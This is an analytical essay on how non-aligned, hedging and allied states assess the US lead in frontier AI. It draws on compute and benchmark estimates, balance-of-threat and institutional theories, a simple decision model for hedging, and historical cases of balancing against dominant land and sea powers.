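# How Outside States Judge a Technological Lead, and What It Does to Alliances

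## The lead, the blocs and the states outside them

When one state or bloc moves far ahead of its rivals in a technology that matters for power and wealth, governments outside the rivalry have to decide whether the leader is a threat, a supplier or both. Governments faced this question when British firms owned most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and again when only the United States had atomic bombs. They face it now over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which come almost entirely from companies in the United States and China.

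India, for example, has no military alliance with the United States or China and builds no frontier AI system of its own. If a ministry in Delhi wants an AI system that can find security holes in the software behind the power grid, it can rent an American model over the internet. That model will probably be the best available, but its developer or the American government can switch it off. The ministry can instead download a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's permission. That model will be some months behind, and further behind on security work, and it comes from a neighbour with which India has an unsettled border. Or India can pay for a model of its own. According to *Capability club*, a 2026 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the cost of catching up is probably prohibitive for any single country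 in this position. Even a home-grown model would need foreign chips. The options therefore differ mainly in whom India would depend on and how suddenly that dependence could harm it.

### How large the AI lead is

A technological lead is a gap in a strategically important technology that rivals cannot close quickly. Chips are the clearest example in AI. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates on its *Geopolitics of AI* page that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. A decisive lead is large enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals. A state would have such a lead if its AI could locate and disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them.

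Computing power is the easiest part of the AI lead to count. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Counted by owner instead of location, China's share was just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and it has been falling. An older dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, covered only AI supercomputers and gave the United States about 75% and China 15%. Because these counts measure different things, the Chinese figures of 15%, 10% and 5% do not show a decline over time. The European Union has under 5%, as NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reports.

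All the figures for China are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and one on the demand for them. Both came to about 2.8 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one Nvidia chip, but ChinaTalk considers the number reliable only to within a factor of ten. Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Even if China had twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimates, the United States would still have more than three times as much as China.

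The lead in models is narrower and depends more on how it is measured. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The headline's "near parity" rests on a performance gap of 2.7% on Arena, a service that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In March 2026 the best American model had an Arena score of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The percentage means very little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference in points matters. A difference of 39 points implies that people would prefer the American model in roughly 56% of direct comparisons. These preferences reflect style as well as ability.

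Chinese models trail American ones by months on broad sets of tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of which it had reason to think no developer could have trained on.

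The strongest challenge to these estimates came in July 2026, when the Chinese firm Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI on Arena's rankings for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. CAISI and its British counterpart then tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, where it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI gave the cyber result a wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The two countries may be level for a ministry that wants web pages, but probably not for one responsible for the power grid.

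Open-weight models lag closed ones by less than many governments might expect. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 they trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open models is largely China's lag too. CAISI judged in July that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the American frontier. Estimates of the lag range from four to eight months because they use different tests and different models, and a careful planner would use the whole range.

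None of this shows that the lead is decisive. Anthropic, which stands to gain from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of a better one) and the evasion of export controls. Part of its case is a forecast, which could prove correct, that each month of lead would bring a larger advantage than the last because AI increasingly helps to train new AI.

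A country can also lead in areas of AI other than frontier capability. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, described Chinese industry and officials as more concerned with efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machinery. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the American Congress on China, warned that the United States could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the world's users and the power to set technical standards.

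### Capability and access

How far ahead a leader is and who may use its systems are separate matters. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) explains how the same lead could give other countries very different kinds of access. If Washington treats AI mainly as a weapon, it will share its best models only with trusted governments, which will have to qualify by guarding model weights and policing the re-export of chips. If it treats AI more like oil, it will sell widely, and buyers will mainly need money. It can also trade access for allegiance, as the Biden administration's since-rescinded diffusion framework did by letting only a favoured group of countries import frontier chips in large numbers. The essay's hardest case is one where the United States restricts access to its systems and China gives its own away. An outside state must then pay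 heavily for access to frontier systems, or accept the cheaper Chinese offer and risk finding out later that the restricted capabilities were the ones that mattered.

Foreign users get access to the leader's AI models through companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers. A ministry that rents a model therefore relies on a developer, a cloud company and American export policy, and a problem with any of the three could end its access. Access denial means that a leader refuses to supply or withdraws a technology that others rely on, as when American models were cut off in June 2026.

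Hosting advanced chips does not by itself give a state control over their computing power. The Chinese company ByteDance uses 36,000 of them in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NDTV. Open weights give a government more control, because nobody can recall a model it has already downloaded. But the government still needs chips to run the model, and it relies on the developer to publish the next version. An Indian ministry running Kimi K3 on Nvidia hardware would depend on both China and the United States.

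### Neutral, non-aligned, hedging, allied

In AI, one bloc consists of the United States and its treaty allies. The other, looser bloc consists of China, North Korea (its only formal ally) and a wider circle of partners. An outside state, such as India, belongs to neither bloc. A dependent ally is a member of the leader's alliance that relies on the leader for the technology, as Japan relies on American models. Outside states differ a good deal from one another, which affects what anyone can learn from their behaviour.

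Switzerland and Austria are legally neutral. Figiaconi (2025), in *Choosing not to choose*, traces their status to articles of the Swiss constitution and to an Austrian constitutional law of 1955. The international law of neutrality concerns conduct in war and has no rule about whose software a neutral state may buy in peacetime. Austria applies the European Union's AI Act alongside about twenty NATO members.

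India and Indonesia are non-aligned by policy. Both helped found the Non-Aligned Movement during the Cold War and publicly refused to join either superpower's bloc, out of political conviction rather than legal duty. Figiaconi uses the term "non-aligned" only for that era, although both governments still keep out of alliances. He also quotes an older study, which observed that non-aligned states often assumed a great power would help them if they needed it. A non-aligned government may therefore feel safer than its lack of allies suggests.

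Many Southeast Asian states hedge, meaning that they cooperate with a power while keeping insurance against it. Singapore, for example, hosts American warships and trades heavily with China. The political scientist Kuik, whom Figiaconi quotes, calls a policy hedging only if a state refuses to take sides, adopts measures that pull in opposite directions, and uses those measures to protect present gains while keeping a fallback. Hedging states do not announce the policy because doing so would make both powers suspicious. Researchers therefore have to infer it from conduct, and an undecided government can look much the same. Hedging can also overlap with non-alignment and alliance membership. Some scholars think almost every state in Southeast Asia now hedges, which would include non-aligned Indonesia, and others apply the word to alliance members that insure themselves against abandonment.

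Japan, Germany and Canada are dependent allies whose governments decided long ago which great power to stand with. They worry that their protector may leave or demand more for staying. ECFR gives Britain as an example. In its account, the "special relationship" began to erode when the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions.

Evidence about one of these groups does not carry over to another without further argument, because they have different things to lose. Suppose a survey finds that most Germans distrust American AI companies. The German government may do little about it because it needs American military protection, or it may complain loudly because the alliance gives it a channel for complaints. The same result would mean something different in Indonesia, which has no American security guarantee to lose and can buy Chinese models without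 offending an ally. Studies of hedging, in turn, may not apply to Canada, because they describe governments unsure which great power will dominate their region, and Canada has no such doubt about North America.

The phrase "middle power" hides these differences. AI Frontiers suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand, which includes Canada, India and, read literally, Russia. ECFR's list has the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Apart from a few neutral EU countries, India is the only member of that list outside the American alliance system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead counts places that host no frontier developer but still influence how others use and regulate the models, which brings in Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil. It treats France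 and Canada as borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models that fall below the computing threshold for the frontier. That definition suits a study of regulation, since every country on the list has to govern models from companies it cannot license or tax, but it does not show who would defend whom in a war. Findings about "middle powers" are therefore usable here only when it is clear which countries they are based on.

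### From the lead to the alliance

The argument that a technological lead reshapes alliances depends on several steps, any of which can fail. A state must have a lead, and other governments must notice it and then judge the leader. Balance-of-threat theory holds that this judgement depends more on perceived danger than on power alone. Legitimacy, the acceptance by other states that a leader has a right to its role, may also matter more than power alone. A government grants legitimacy if it adopts American safety standards because it thinks the United States is entitled to write them, but not if it adopts them to keep its access.

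A government has to turn its judgement of the leader into policy. Balancing means building arms or forming alliances to offset a stronger state, as France and Russia did when they allied against Germany in the 1890s. Soft balancing means resisting by diplomatic, institutional or economic means, as France, Germany and Russia did when they opposed the American invasion of Iraq at the United Nations in 2003. Bandwagoning means aligning with the stronger or more threatening state, as Italy did when it entered the war on Germany's side in June 1940. Hedging means avoiding a firm commitment to either side. These labels are hard to apply in AI, because a national model programme might be balancing against the leader or might be ordinary industrial policy, and its budget could look the same either way. A government may also judge the leader dangerous and do nothing, because every alternative seems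 worse.

The last step is alliance cohesion, meaning how far allies keep common aims, coordinate policy and honour commitments under pressure. Cohesion broke down at Suez in 1956, when the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt. Dependent ally governments affect cohesion directly, while outside states can affect it only indirectly, for instance by joining one of the blocs or offering a bloc's members another supplier.

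Alliances can also affect the lead. AI Frontiers points out that a leader's strategy may suffer if it pushes partners into the rival's camp or makes them unwilling to adopt the leader's rules. A leader that loses partners may also lose markets and suppliers that helped sustain its lead. Denying access to the technology can change how other governments judge the leader even when the size of the lead stays the same. If India moved its ministries to Chinese models the month after an American restriction, for example, the move might be due entirely to the restriction rather than to the lead.

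## How an outside state judges a technological lead

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist scholar of the late Cold War, thought that a state's power alone was enough to alarm others. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, and a leading state's good intentions may not outlast its next change of government, so a prudent government judges that state by what it could do. *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) quotes Waltz's conclusion that lesser powers with a real choice "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them". Waltz applied this only where the weaker side could muster enough strength to deter an attack. Applied to AI, his claim implies that India would lean towards China because the United States is ahead, unless China were too far behind to be of use.

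### Power and threat

Stephen Walt replied that governments respond to threat, and that power is only one part of it. He set out this argument, known as balance-of-threat theory, in a 1985 article and at length in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that a state is more threatening if it has more people, industry and soldiers (aggregate power), is close by, has the means to attack, and is believed to mean harm. If two states are equally powerful, Walt expects other governments to align against the one that seems more aggressive.

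Walt's evidence against Waltz begins with twentieth-century coalitions. At the start of the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to one. These totals are weaker evidence than they look, because a coalition that forms against a strong state often ends up stronger than its target. The Cold War is a better test because it allows a comparison between single states. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet most of the industrial world allied with the United States. By the 1980s the American alliance system produced more than three times as much as the Soviet one.

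*The Origins of Alliances* tests the theory on the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. Walt examined 36 alliances, involving 86 separate decisions by governments, to see whether each government was moved by fear of a threat, the wish to appease one, shared ideology, foreign aid or foreign infiltration of its politics. He found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. Ideology mattered less than threat, and neither aid nor infiltration was a powerful cause of alignment by itself. Most of these governments were choosing among rival neighbours and superpower patrons, so they were more like today's outside states than like members of NATO. Stuenkel (2013), in *Book review*, points out that Walt departs from earlier realists by emphasising perception, although his approach remains realist. The study covers a single region and depends on one scholar's reading of each decision, so larger statistical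 tests are needed to settle how often states balance in general.

Walt's later article examined Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and the Iranian case illustrates his argument. In 1946 Soviet troops stayed in Iran after the British and Americans had left. The Iranian prime minister, Qavam, first tried to conciliate Moscow by negotiating an oil agreement and, in August, bringing three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. He and the Shah also repeatedly asked the American ambassador what concrete help they could expect, and received cautious answers. In October the Shah nevertheless ordered Qavam to expel the communists. The United States announced a sale of military equipment eleven days later. Walt concludes that Iran resisted its dangerous neighbour without any firm American guarantee. Other historians, whom he cites, think that the ambassador's private urging was crucial.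 In both accounts, Iran turned to the stronger superpower, which was also the more distant one.

These cases cannot show which element of threat led states to form alliances. The Soviet Union was powerful, well armed and apparently hostile to Iran, and it was also Iran's neighbor. Using perceived intentions to explain alliances also risks circular reasoning, since a researcher can always infer from an alliance that its target must have looked threatening. Walt concedes that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure, but answers that the balance of power is too.

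### What a lead in software does to each part of threat

Walt did not write about software, so what follows extends his theory and is not one of his findings.

An AI lead adds to aggregate power to the extent that it makes the leader's firms, laboratories and armed forces more productive. That takes time, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a better model. The United States was also the largest power before it led in AI. Other governments formed their view of its size long ago, and a little extra growth may not change that view much. A fast, compounding gain in output or weapons research would change it more.

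Software changes the effect of proximity more. Distance reassures states because armies and fleets are harder to use far from home, which helps to explain why Iran feared the Soviet Union and courted the United States. But a cyber operation launched from Virginia costs about the same against Brazil's power grid as against Mexico's. Software therefore weakens an advantage the United States has had with almost every country outside the Americas. It changes India's view of China less, because China's army is across a disputed border whatever happens in AI.

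A model's offensive capability depends heavily on who else has access to it. A model that finds security holes helps attackers break in and defenders make repairs, and an outside government cannot tell from the model which use the leader intends. If the outside state can use the same model, it can search its own systems first, and the lead is less dangerous to it. If the leader restricts the model to its own agencies and trusted allies, the same technical gap leaves the outside state exposed. So a restriction meant to keep a dangerous capability from hostile actors can make the leader look more threatening to countries that were not hostile.

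Perceived intentions probably matter most, because outside states have little else to judge by. They can count missile silos by satellite and see whether tanks are massing near a border, but they cannot observe the purpose of a model. They have to infer it from conduct, such as whom the leader has cut off, what it asked for in return for supply, and how its officials talk about other countries. They must also decide whose intentions count, since the company that runs the model and the government that licenses its export may want different things.

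Walt's four components cover the harm a state could do by attacking, but not the harm a supplier can do by cutting off supply. The closest thing in his work is foreign aid, which he found to be an ineffective source of leverage "except under very unusual conditions". That finding should discourage a leading state from expecting gratitude for its exports. But a near-monopoly on something that ministries use every day could well be one of those unusual conditions. Egypt in the 1960s could seek arms from more than one country, whereas a government whose tax office runs on an American model may have no comparable alternative.

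States may also side with a leader for reasons other than fear. Lebovic (2004), in *Unity in Action*, cites the political scientist Randall Schweller's argument that states may bandwagon because they expect to gain or because they see the stronger coalition as the "wave of the future". Figiaconi cites studies in which governments bandwagoned for status or to keep their own rulers in power. A small state may therefore sign up for American AI without having considered whether America is a threat.

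### Identity, regime type and misperception

Constructivists, who hold that norms and identities shape what states want and fear, doubt that any list of material components can capture threat. Britain has enough nuclear weapons to devastate the United States, yet no American government worries about them, while a handful in North Korea is a permanent concern. Differences in capability cannot explain this. Walt's theory includes perceived intentions, but that only restates the puzzle, because one still has to explain why British intentions look harmless.

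Lebovic applies this objection to the region Walt studied. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups actors whose behaviour varies together, on two large collections of recorded events between governments, covering 1948 to 1978 and 1966 to 1993. The actors were Egypt, Syria, Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian organisations. He found that agreement prevailed over division among Israel's main adversaries into the 1970s. He concludes that Arab nationalism limited what Arab leaders could do to one another, and that Walt had overstated how much they balanced against one another.

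Walt counted decisions to ally, while Lebovic tracked states' overall conduct. Egypt and Saudi Arabia backed opposite sides in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s while both opposed Israel, so each scholar could find support in the same two countries. A realist could also argue that unity against Israel was itself balancing against a threat. Lebovic answers that the strength, duration and eventual breakup of these alignments point to ideology. His results make it hard to dismiss identity as superficial, but they come from states that shared a language and an enemy, which India and the United States do not.

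Regime type is a narrower version of the same idea. Democracies may find one another less threatening because they expect to bargain and can watch each other's open politics. Walt is sceptical of ideological affinity in general, and his example of the split between China and the Soviet Union shows that governments with the same official ideology can quarrel bitterly. At most, a democratic outside state may give an American lead in AI more benefit of the doubt than a Chinese lead. It would give less if the United States treated fellow democracies roughly.

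Governments also misjudge one another. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that leaders fit new information to what they already believe and tend to see other governments as more centralised and deliberate than they are. They also assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious to everyone. If an American AI company suspended service in Jakarta over a billing dispute, Indonesian officials might well believe the White House had ordered it. If Indonesia then bought a Chinese system as insurance, American officials who knew they had meant no harm might see the purchase as a defection.

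Walt is more optimistic that events correct such errors. The belief that Britain was still a superpower did not last long after 1945, and the slow response to Nazi Germany ended once Hitler's aims were beyond doubt. The German example offers little comfort, because Hitler had already done great harm by then. Corrections may also come too late to be useful in a field where the best model changes every few months.

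Leaders also misjudge how others will react to them. According to *The Origins of Alliances*, Germany's leaders before 1914 dismissed the possibility that France would ally with Russia, or that Britain would settle its differences with Russia, and then helped bring both about by their own actions. In Walt's view, American officials made a different mistake, which was to assume that strength attracts allies. In a 1953 policy document, they warned that allies who doubted American strength or will would be tempted by neutralism. Soviet leaders similarly believed that each gain would make the next one easier. A government that thinks this way will expect a technological lead to win friends by itself, and will see little need to reassure other states.

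### The credibility problem

A technological leader may try to reassure outside states by promising them steady supply on fair terms. They are most likely to believe the promise if breaking it would hurt the leader, and most of the punishment has to come from those states themselves. They can buy from a rival, close a military base or refuse to cooperate on other matters. These penalties weaken as the lead grows, because the rival's product becomes a poorer substitute and a state that switches hurts itself more than it hurts the leader.

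Suppose the leader would gain 5 by cutting off a partner to force a trade concession. If the partner and its neighbours could respond by moving to another supplier, and the leader would lose 8 as a result, it would do better to keep its promise. If the lead grows until few of them can move, and the leader would lose only 2 from their departures, it would do better to break its promise. The partner can then rely on that promise much less, even though the leader's intentions have not changed.

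Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, wrote that to ally with the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", and thought it safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their allies. A leading state may sincerely intend to behave well and still lose partners, because it cannot prove that it will behave well in five years.

### Whether a leader can bind itself

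The best-known answer is in Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000), a study of the settlements that followed great wars. A state that wins such a war gains a windfall of power. It can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they willingly support. To build that order, it must calm their fears of domination and abandonment. Both fears have an equivalent in AI, where a leading state might extract concessions by threatening to cut other states off, or might decide that it needs the computing power for itself.

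Ikenberry's solution is strategic restraint. The leader accepts rules and joint institutions that limit what it can do with its advantage, and weaker states in return commit to an order that suits the leader. Such institutions, in his phrase, "limit the returns to power", so a state that loses one dispute knows that its loss is limited and that the winner has not gained a permanent advantage. The institutions become harder to leave over time as governments build other commitments around them. The leader gives up some gains now for an order that may outlast its superiority. Britain moved in this direction after 1815. The United States went much further between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and the security treaty with Japan.

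Ikenberry argues that two conditions make the bargain more likely. One is a large gap in power, because a very strong state can forgo short-term gains and weak states have more to fear without an agreement. The other is democracy, which he thinks makes institutions "stickier" and the leader's conduct easier to trust. But a wider power gap also worsens the credibility problem, because a binding promise becomes easier for the leader to break even as it becomes more valuable to everyone. The promise's credibility therefore depends largely on whether institutions and democratic politics restrain the leader.

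Ikenberry's main evidence is what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he argued that realists had expected American alliances to decay without a common enemy, and that binding institutions explain why the alliances lasted. *After Victory* adds that the United States by then led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries, yet other states showed very little sign of balancing against it. This evidence concerns Western Europe and Japan, which are dependent allies, and applies less to countries such as India that stayed outside the institutions.

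In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller called Ikenberry's *After Victory* a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions bind in the way Ikenberry describes. Realists object that a powerful state will break its commitments when the stakes are high enough, which is when weak states most need protection. NATO membership did not protect Britain and France from American pressure during the Suez crisis. In 1971 the Nixon administration announced its opening to China without consulting Japan, its main ally in Asia. After 1945 the British and French governments did not trust a purely European institution to contain a revived Germany, and wanted American power on the continent as well.

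NATO's survival fits the realist account about as well as it fits Ikenberry's. Its members may have stayed because they had no better protector and thought the United States had little wish to harm them. Ikenberry mentions another realist explanation, that American power had grown too great for balancing to work. A better test would be a case where a leader kept a burdensome promise that it could safely have broken, but such cases are hard to identify from outside.

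Binding would probably also be harder in AI. Ikenberry's settlements came after wars had destroyed the old order and brought governments together to build a new one. A state can gain a technological lead in peacetime, with no conference to settle the terms, and private companies control much of what that state would be promising. Still, some commitments would depend less on goodwill than others. A treaty clause guaranteeing a year's notice before any cut-off works only if the leader keeps its word. A working copy of the model on servers in the partner's territory would limit the damage even if the leader broke its word, though few developers would accept the risk of theft.

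### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can describe the choice an outside state faces. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate how the considerations fit together.

Access to the leader's AI is worth *b* to the state. With probability *p* the leader cuts the state off or coerces it, at a cost of *L*. The cost may exceed *b*, because a ministry that has rebuilt its work around a system is worse off without it than if it had never had it. The state can also pay *c* for an alternative, such as an open-weight model and the chips to run it. Used alone, the alternative yields a fraction *f* of what the leader's system is worth. Held in reserve beside the leader's system, it reduces the loss from a cut-off to *r* × *L*. The expected values are:

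- depending on the leader: *b* − *pL*
- hedging, with both systems: *b* − *c* − *prL*
- going without the leader: *fb* − *c*

Hedging is better than dependence when *p* exceeds *c* / (*L*(1 − *r*)). Going without the leader is better than hedging when *p* exceeds *b*(1 − *f*) / (*rL*).

A modest lead might have *b* = 10, *L* = 20, *c* = 3, *f* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.4. Dependence is then worth 10 − 20*p*, hedging 7 − 8*p*, and going without the leader 3. The state should depend on the leader if it puts the risk below 25%, hedge if it puts the risk between 25% and 50%, and go without the leader if it puts the risk higher. With a larger lead, access is worth more, a cut-off hurts more, and the alternative is worse both as a replacement and as insurance. The second row of the table shows an example. The last two rows change fewer assumptions, to show which ones matter.

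| Case | *b* | *L* | *c* | *f* | *r* | Depend if *p* is | Hedge if *p* is | Go without if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest lead | 10 | 20 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Larger lead | 20 | 40 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | below 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.4375 | above 0.4375 |
| Higher stakes, same alternative | 20 | 40 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | below 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
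| Higher stakes, poor insurance | 20 | 40 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | below 0.275 | never | above 0.275 |

With the larger lead, hedging is the best choice only within a narrow range of risk estimates. A government that raised its estimate from 37% to 44% would switch from depending fully on the leader to doing without it. No foreign ministry can estimate such a risk to within seven points, so the kind of error Jervis describes could decide the policy.

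The shrinkage comes entirely from *r*, the share of the loss that remains when the state has a fallback. If the stakes double and the alternative stays as good, hedging is attractive over a wider range, because the state has more to lose and the alternative costs the same. Hedging becomes less attractive when the fallback no longer prevents much of the loss. A fallback can be far behind the frontier and still prevent much of it. An open-weight model that writes mediocre reports but can keep a power grid's monitoring system running has a low *f* and also a low *r*, so a state that owned one could go on hedging against a very large lead. The cost of the alternative also matters. If *c* rises from 3 to 6 in the larger-lead case, hedging is never the best choice.

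The model also holds the risk *p* fixed, which is probably its least realistic feature. If the credibility problem is real, *p* rises with the lead, and if Ikenberry is right, a leader can lower it. At a constant risk of 30%, a state that hedges under the modest lead would choose dependence under the larger one. If the risk also rose to 45%, that state would go without the leader instead. Hedging may change the risk too. It could lower the risk, because a fallback can make a threatened cut-off pointless, or raise it, because a leader might punish states that keep a fallback. With the modest lead and a risk of 30%, hedging is worth 4.6 and dependence 4. If hedging provoked the leader enough to raise the risk to 40%, hedging would be worth only 3.8, and the state would do better to depend on the leader.

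The model understates the risk of going without the leader's technology, because its formula assumes that a leader cannot hurt a state that does not use it. A leader with a strong offensive cyber capability could hurt such a state, which might be an easier target without access to the best defensive tools.

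## Whether states ally against a dominant power

Europe's great powers formed coalitions against Louis XIV, against Napoleon and twice against Germany. Many scholars inferred that states generally ally against a dominant power, and after the Soviet Union collapsed they expected another coalition to form against the United States, but none did. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of great-power alliances and concluded that the rule was much narrower than those scholars had assumed.

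### Coalitions on land and at sea

Levy and Thompson's 2005 article "Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe" compares the military strength of the leading land power with the alliances that other great powers made against it, from 1495 to the end of the twentieth century. As they summarised the result in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. Being the strongest land power was therefore not enough to provoke a coalition. Germany arguably held that position after 1871, yet France and Russia did not ally against it until the 1890s.

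In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) then asked the same question about leading sea powers. In Thompson's work these are, in order, Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Coalitions formed against them much less often than against states that sought to dominate Europe. Concentration of power also had the opposite effect from the one found on land. When the leading sea power held a larger share of the capabilities in the global system, the coalitions against it were fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with it more often than against it. On this evidence, the absence of a coalition against the United States is not surprising, because the United States is a sea power and the rule that states ally against a dominant power came from wars on land.

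The samples are small for a period of five centuries. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, counts 55 to 60 great-power wars since 1495, but these involved only about half a dozen serious bids to dominate Europe, and the sea-power study covers only four leading states. Successive years of British naval supremacy are not independent tests. Counting alliances also leaves out arms races. Germany built a battle fleet against Britain after 1898 without signing a treaty with anyone, which is balancing by any ordinary definition. The pattern at sea also has exceptions, since France, Spain and the Dutch Republic were all at war with Britain by the end of 1780.

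Another weakness, which matters more for applying the result today, is that the leading sea power often financed the coalition against the leading land power. Austria, Prussia and Russia allied with Britain in 1813 because they feared Napoleon, and they might have viewed the Royal Navy quite differently if France had been weak. So some of the goodwill towards sea powers may have come from fear of the leading land power. The years since 1991 offer some evidence against this reading, because no land power threatened to overrun Europe for most of that time, yet the other major powers did not ally against the United States.

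### Why sea powers provoked less resistance

Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what each kind of power wants. Land powers grow by taking territory from their neighbours, while sea powers care more about access to markets, so other great powers can trade with sea powers without losing anything vital. John Mearsheimer, a realist, gives a different reason, which he calls "the stopping power of water". Landing an army on a defended coast is so difficult that great powers separated by an ocean have less to fear from each other, whatever either wants.

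Both accounts fit the record, but they have opposite implications for AI. If water kept other states safe, it would offer them little protection from a leader in software, because cyber operations do not require sending forces across the sea. If they were safe because the sea power wanted customers, a lead in software could be as tolerable as a lead in battleships, as long as the leader keeps selling. Closing the leader's market would test the second account, and would probably alarm customers more than a further rise in the leader's capability.

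The historian S. C. M. Paine restates the argument in *By Land or by Sea* (2025). She argues that sea powers can fight at the edges of a continent while their own economies stay intact, as Britain did in Spain against Napoleon, and that industrial growth made trade a far easier route to power than conquest. This explains why a rich sea power has less reason to seize land. Her essay is an interpretation of history and contains no new count of coalitions.

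In *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) ran a new statistical test on a related question. Among countries with similar military spending, those that put an unusually large share of it into their navies received more diplomatic recognition, projected power further from home and were more likely to start militarised disputes. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that a fleet can go anywhere and leave again, which tempts its owner into distant quarrels where it has little at stake and leaves other states unsure whether it will stay. They did not measure whether other states allied against naval powers, so the result does not contradict Levy and Thompson, but it does weaken the idea that sea powers attract few coalitions because they are peaceful. An AI leader resembles a naval power in that it can intervene from a distance and withdraw with little loss to itself.

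### When nobody stopped the strongest state

Even on land, the European pattern may be unusual. Levy considers it an open puzzle why balancing blocked domination in Europe for a thousand years while other continental systems ended under a single power. In China's Warring States period, seven large kingdoms competed for more than two centuries before one of them, Qin, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. The others had formed alliances against Qin several times, but Qin broke these up by bribing some members and attacking others.

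For "Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and six colleagues commissioned eight case studies, covering more than 2,000 years, to see whether states balanced against the strongest state and whether that prevented hegemony. They found no general tendency towards balance. States often saw the danger and tried to respond, but they left the work to one another, could not agree on who the main threat was, or could not copy the reforms that had made the leader strong. Where no state took over, it was often because the strongest could not administer what it had conquered or because new states had entered the system from outside. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History*, includes Assyria, Greece, Rome, India, China, the Americas and East Asia.

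The Greek and Roman cases show how this happened. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BC, many cities submitted or stayed out of the war, and the victors' monument at Delphi lists only 31 peoples. Around 201 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Macedon, which was closer than Rome and seemed more threatening. Rome defeated Macedon and within about sixty years controlled Greece. Rhodes and Pergamum had balanced against the greater threat, as Walt's threat theory predicts, and as a result came under a power stronger than Macedon.

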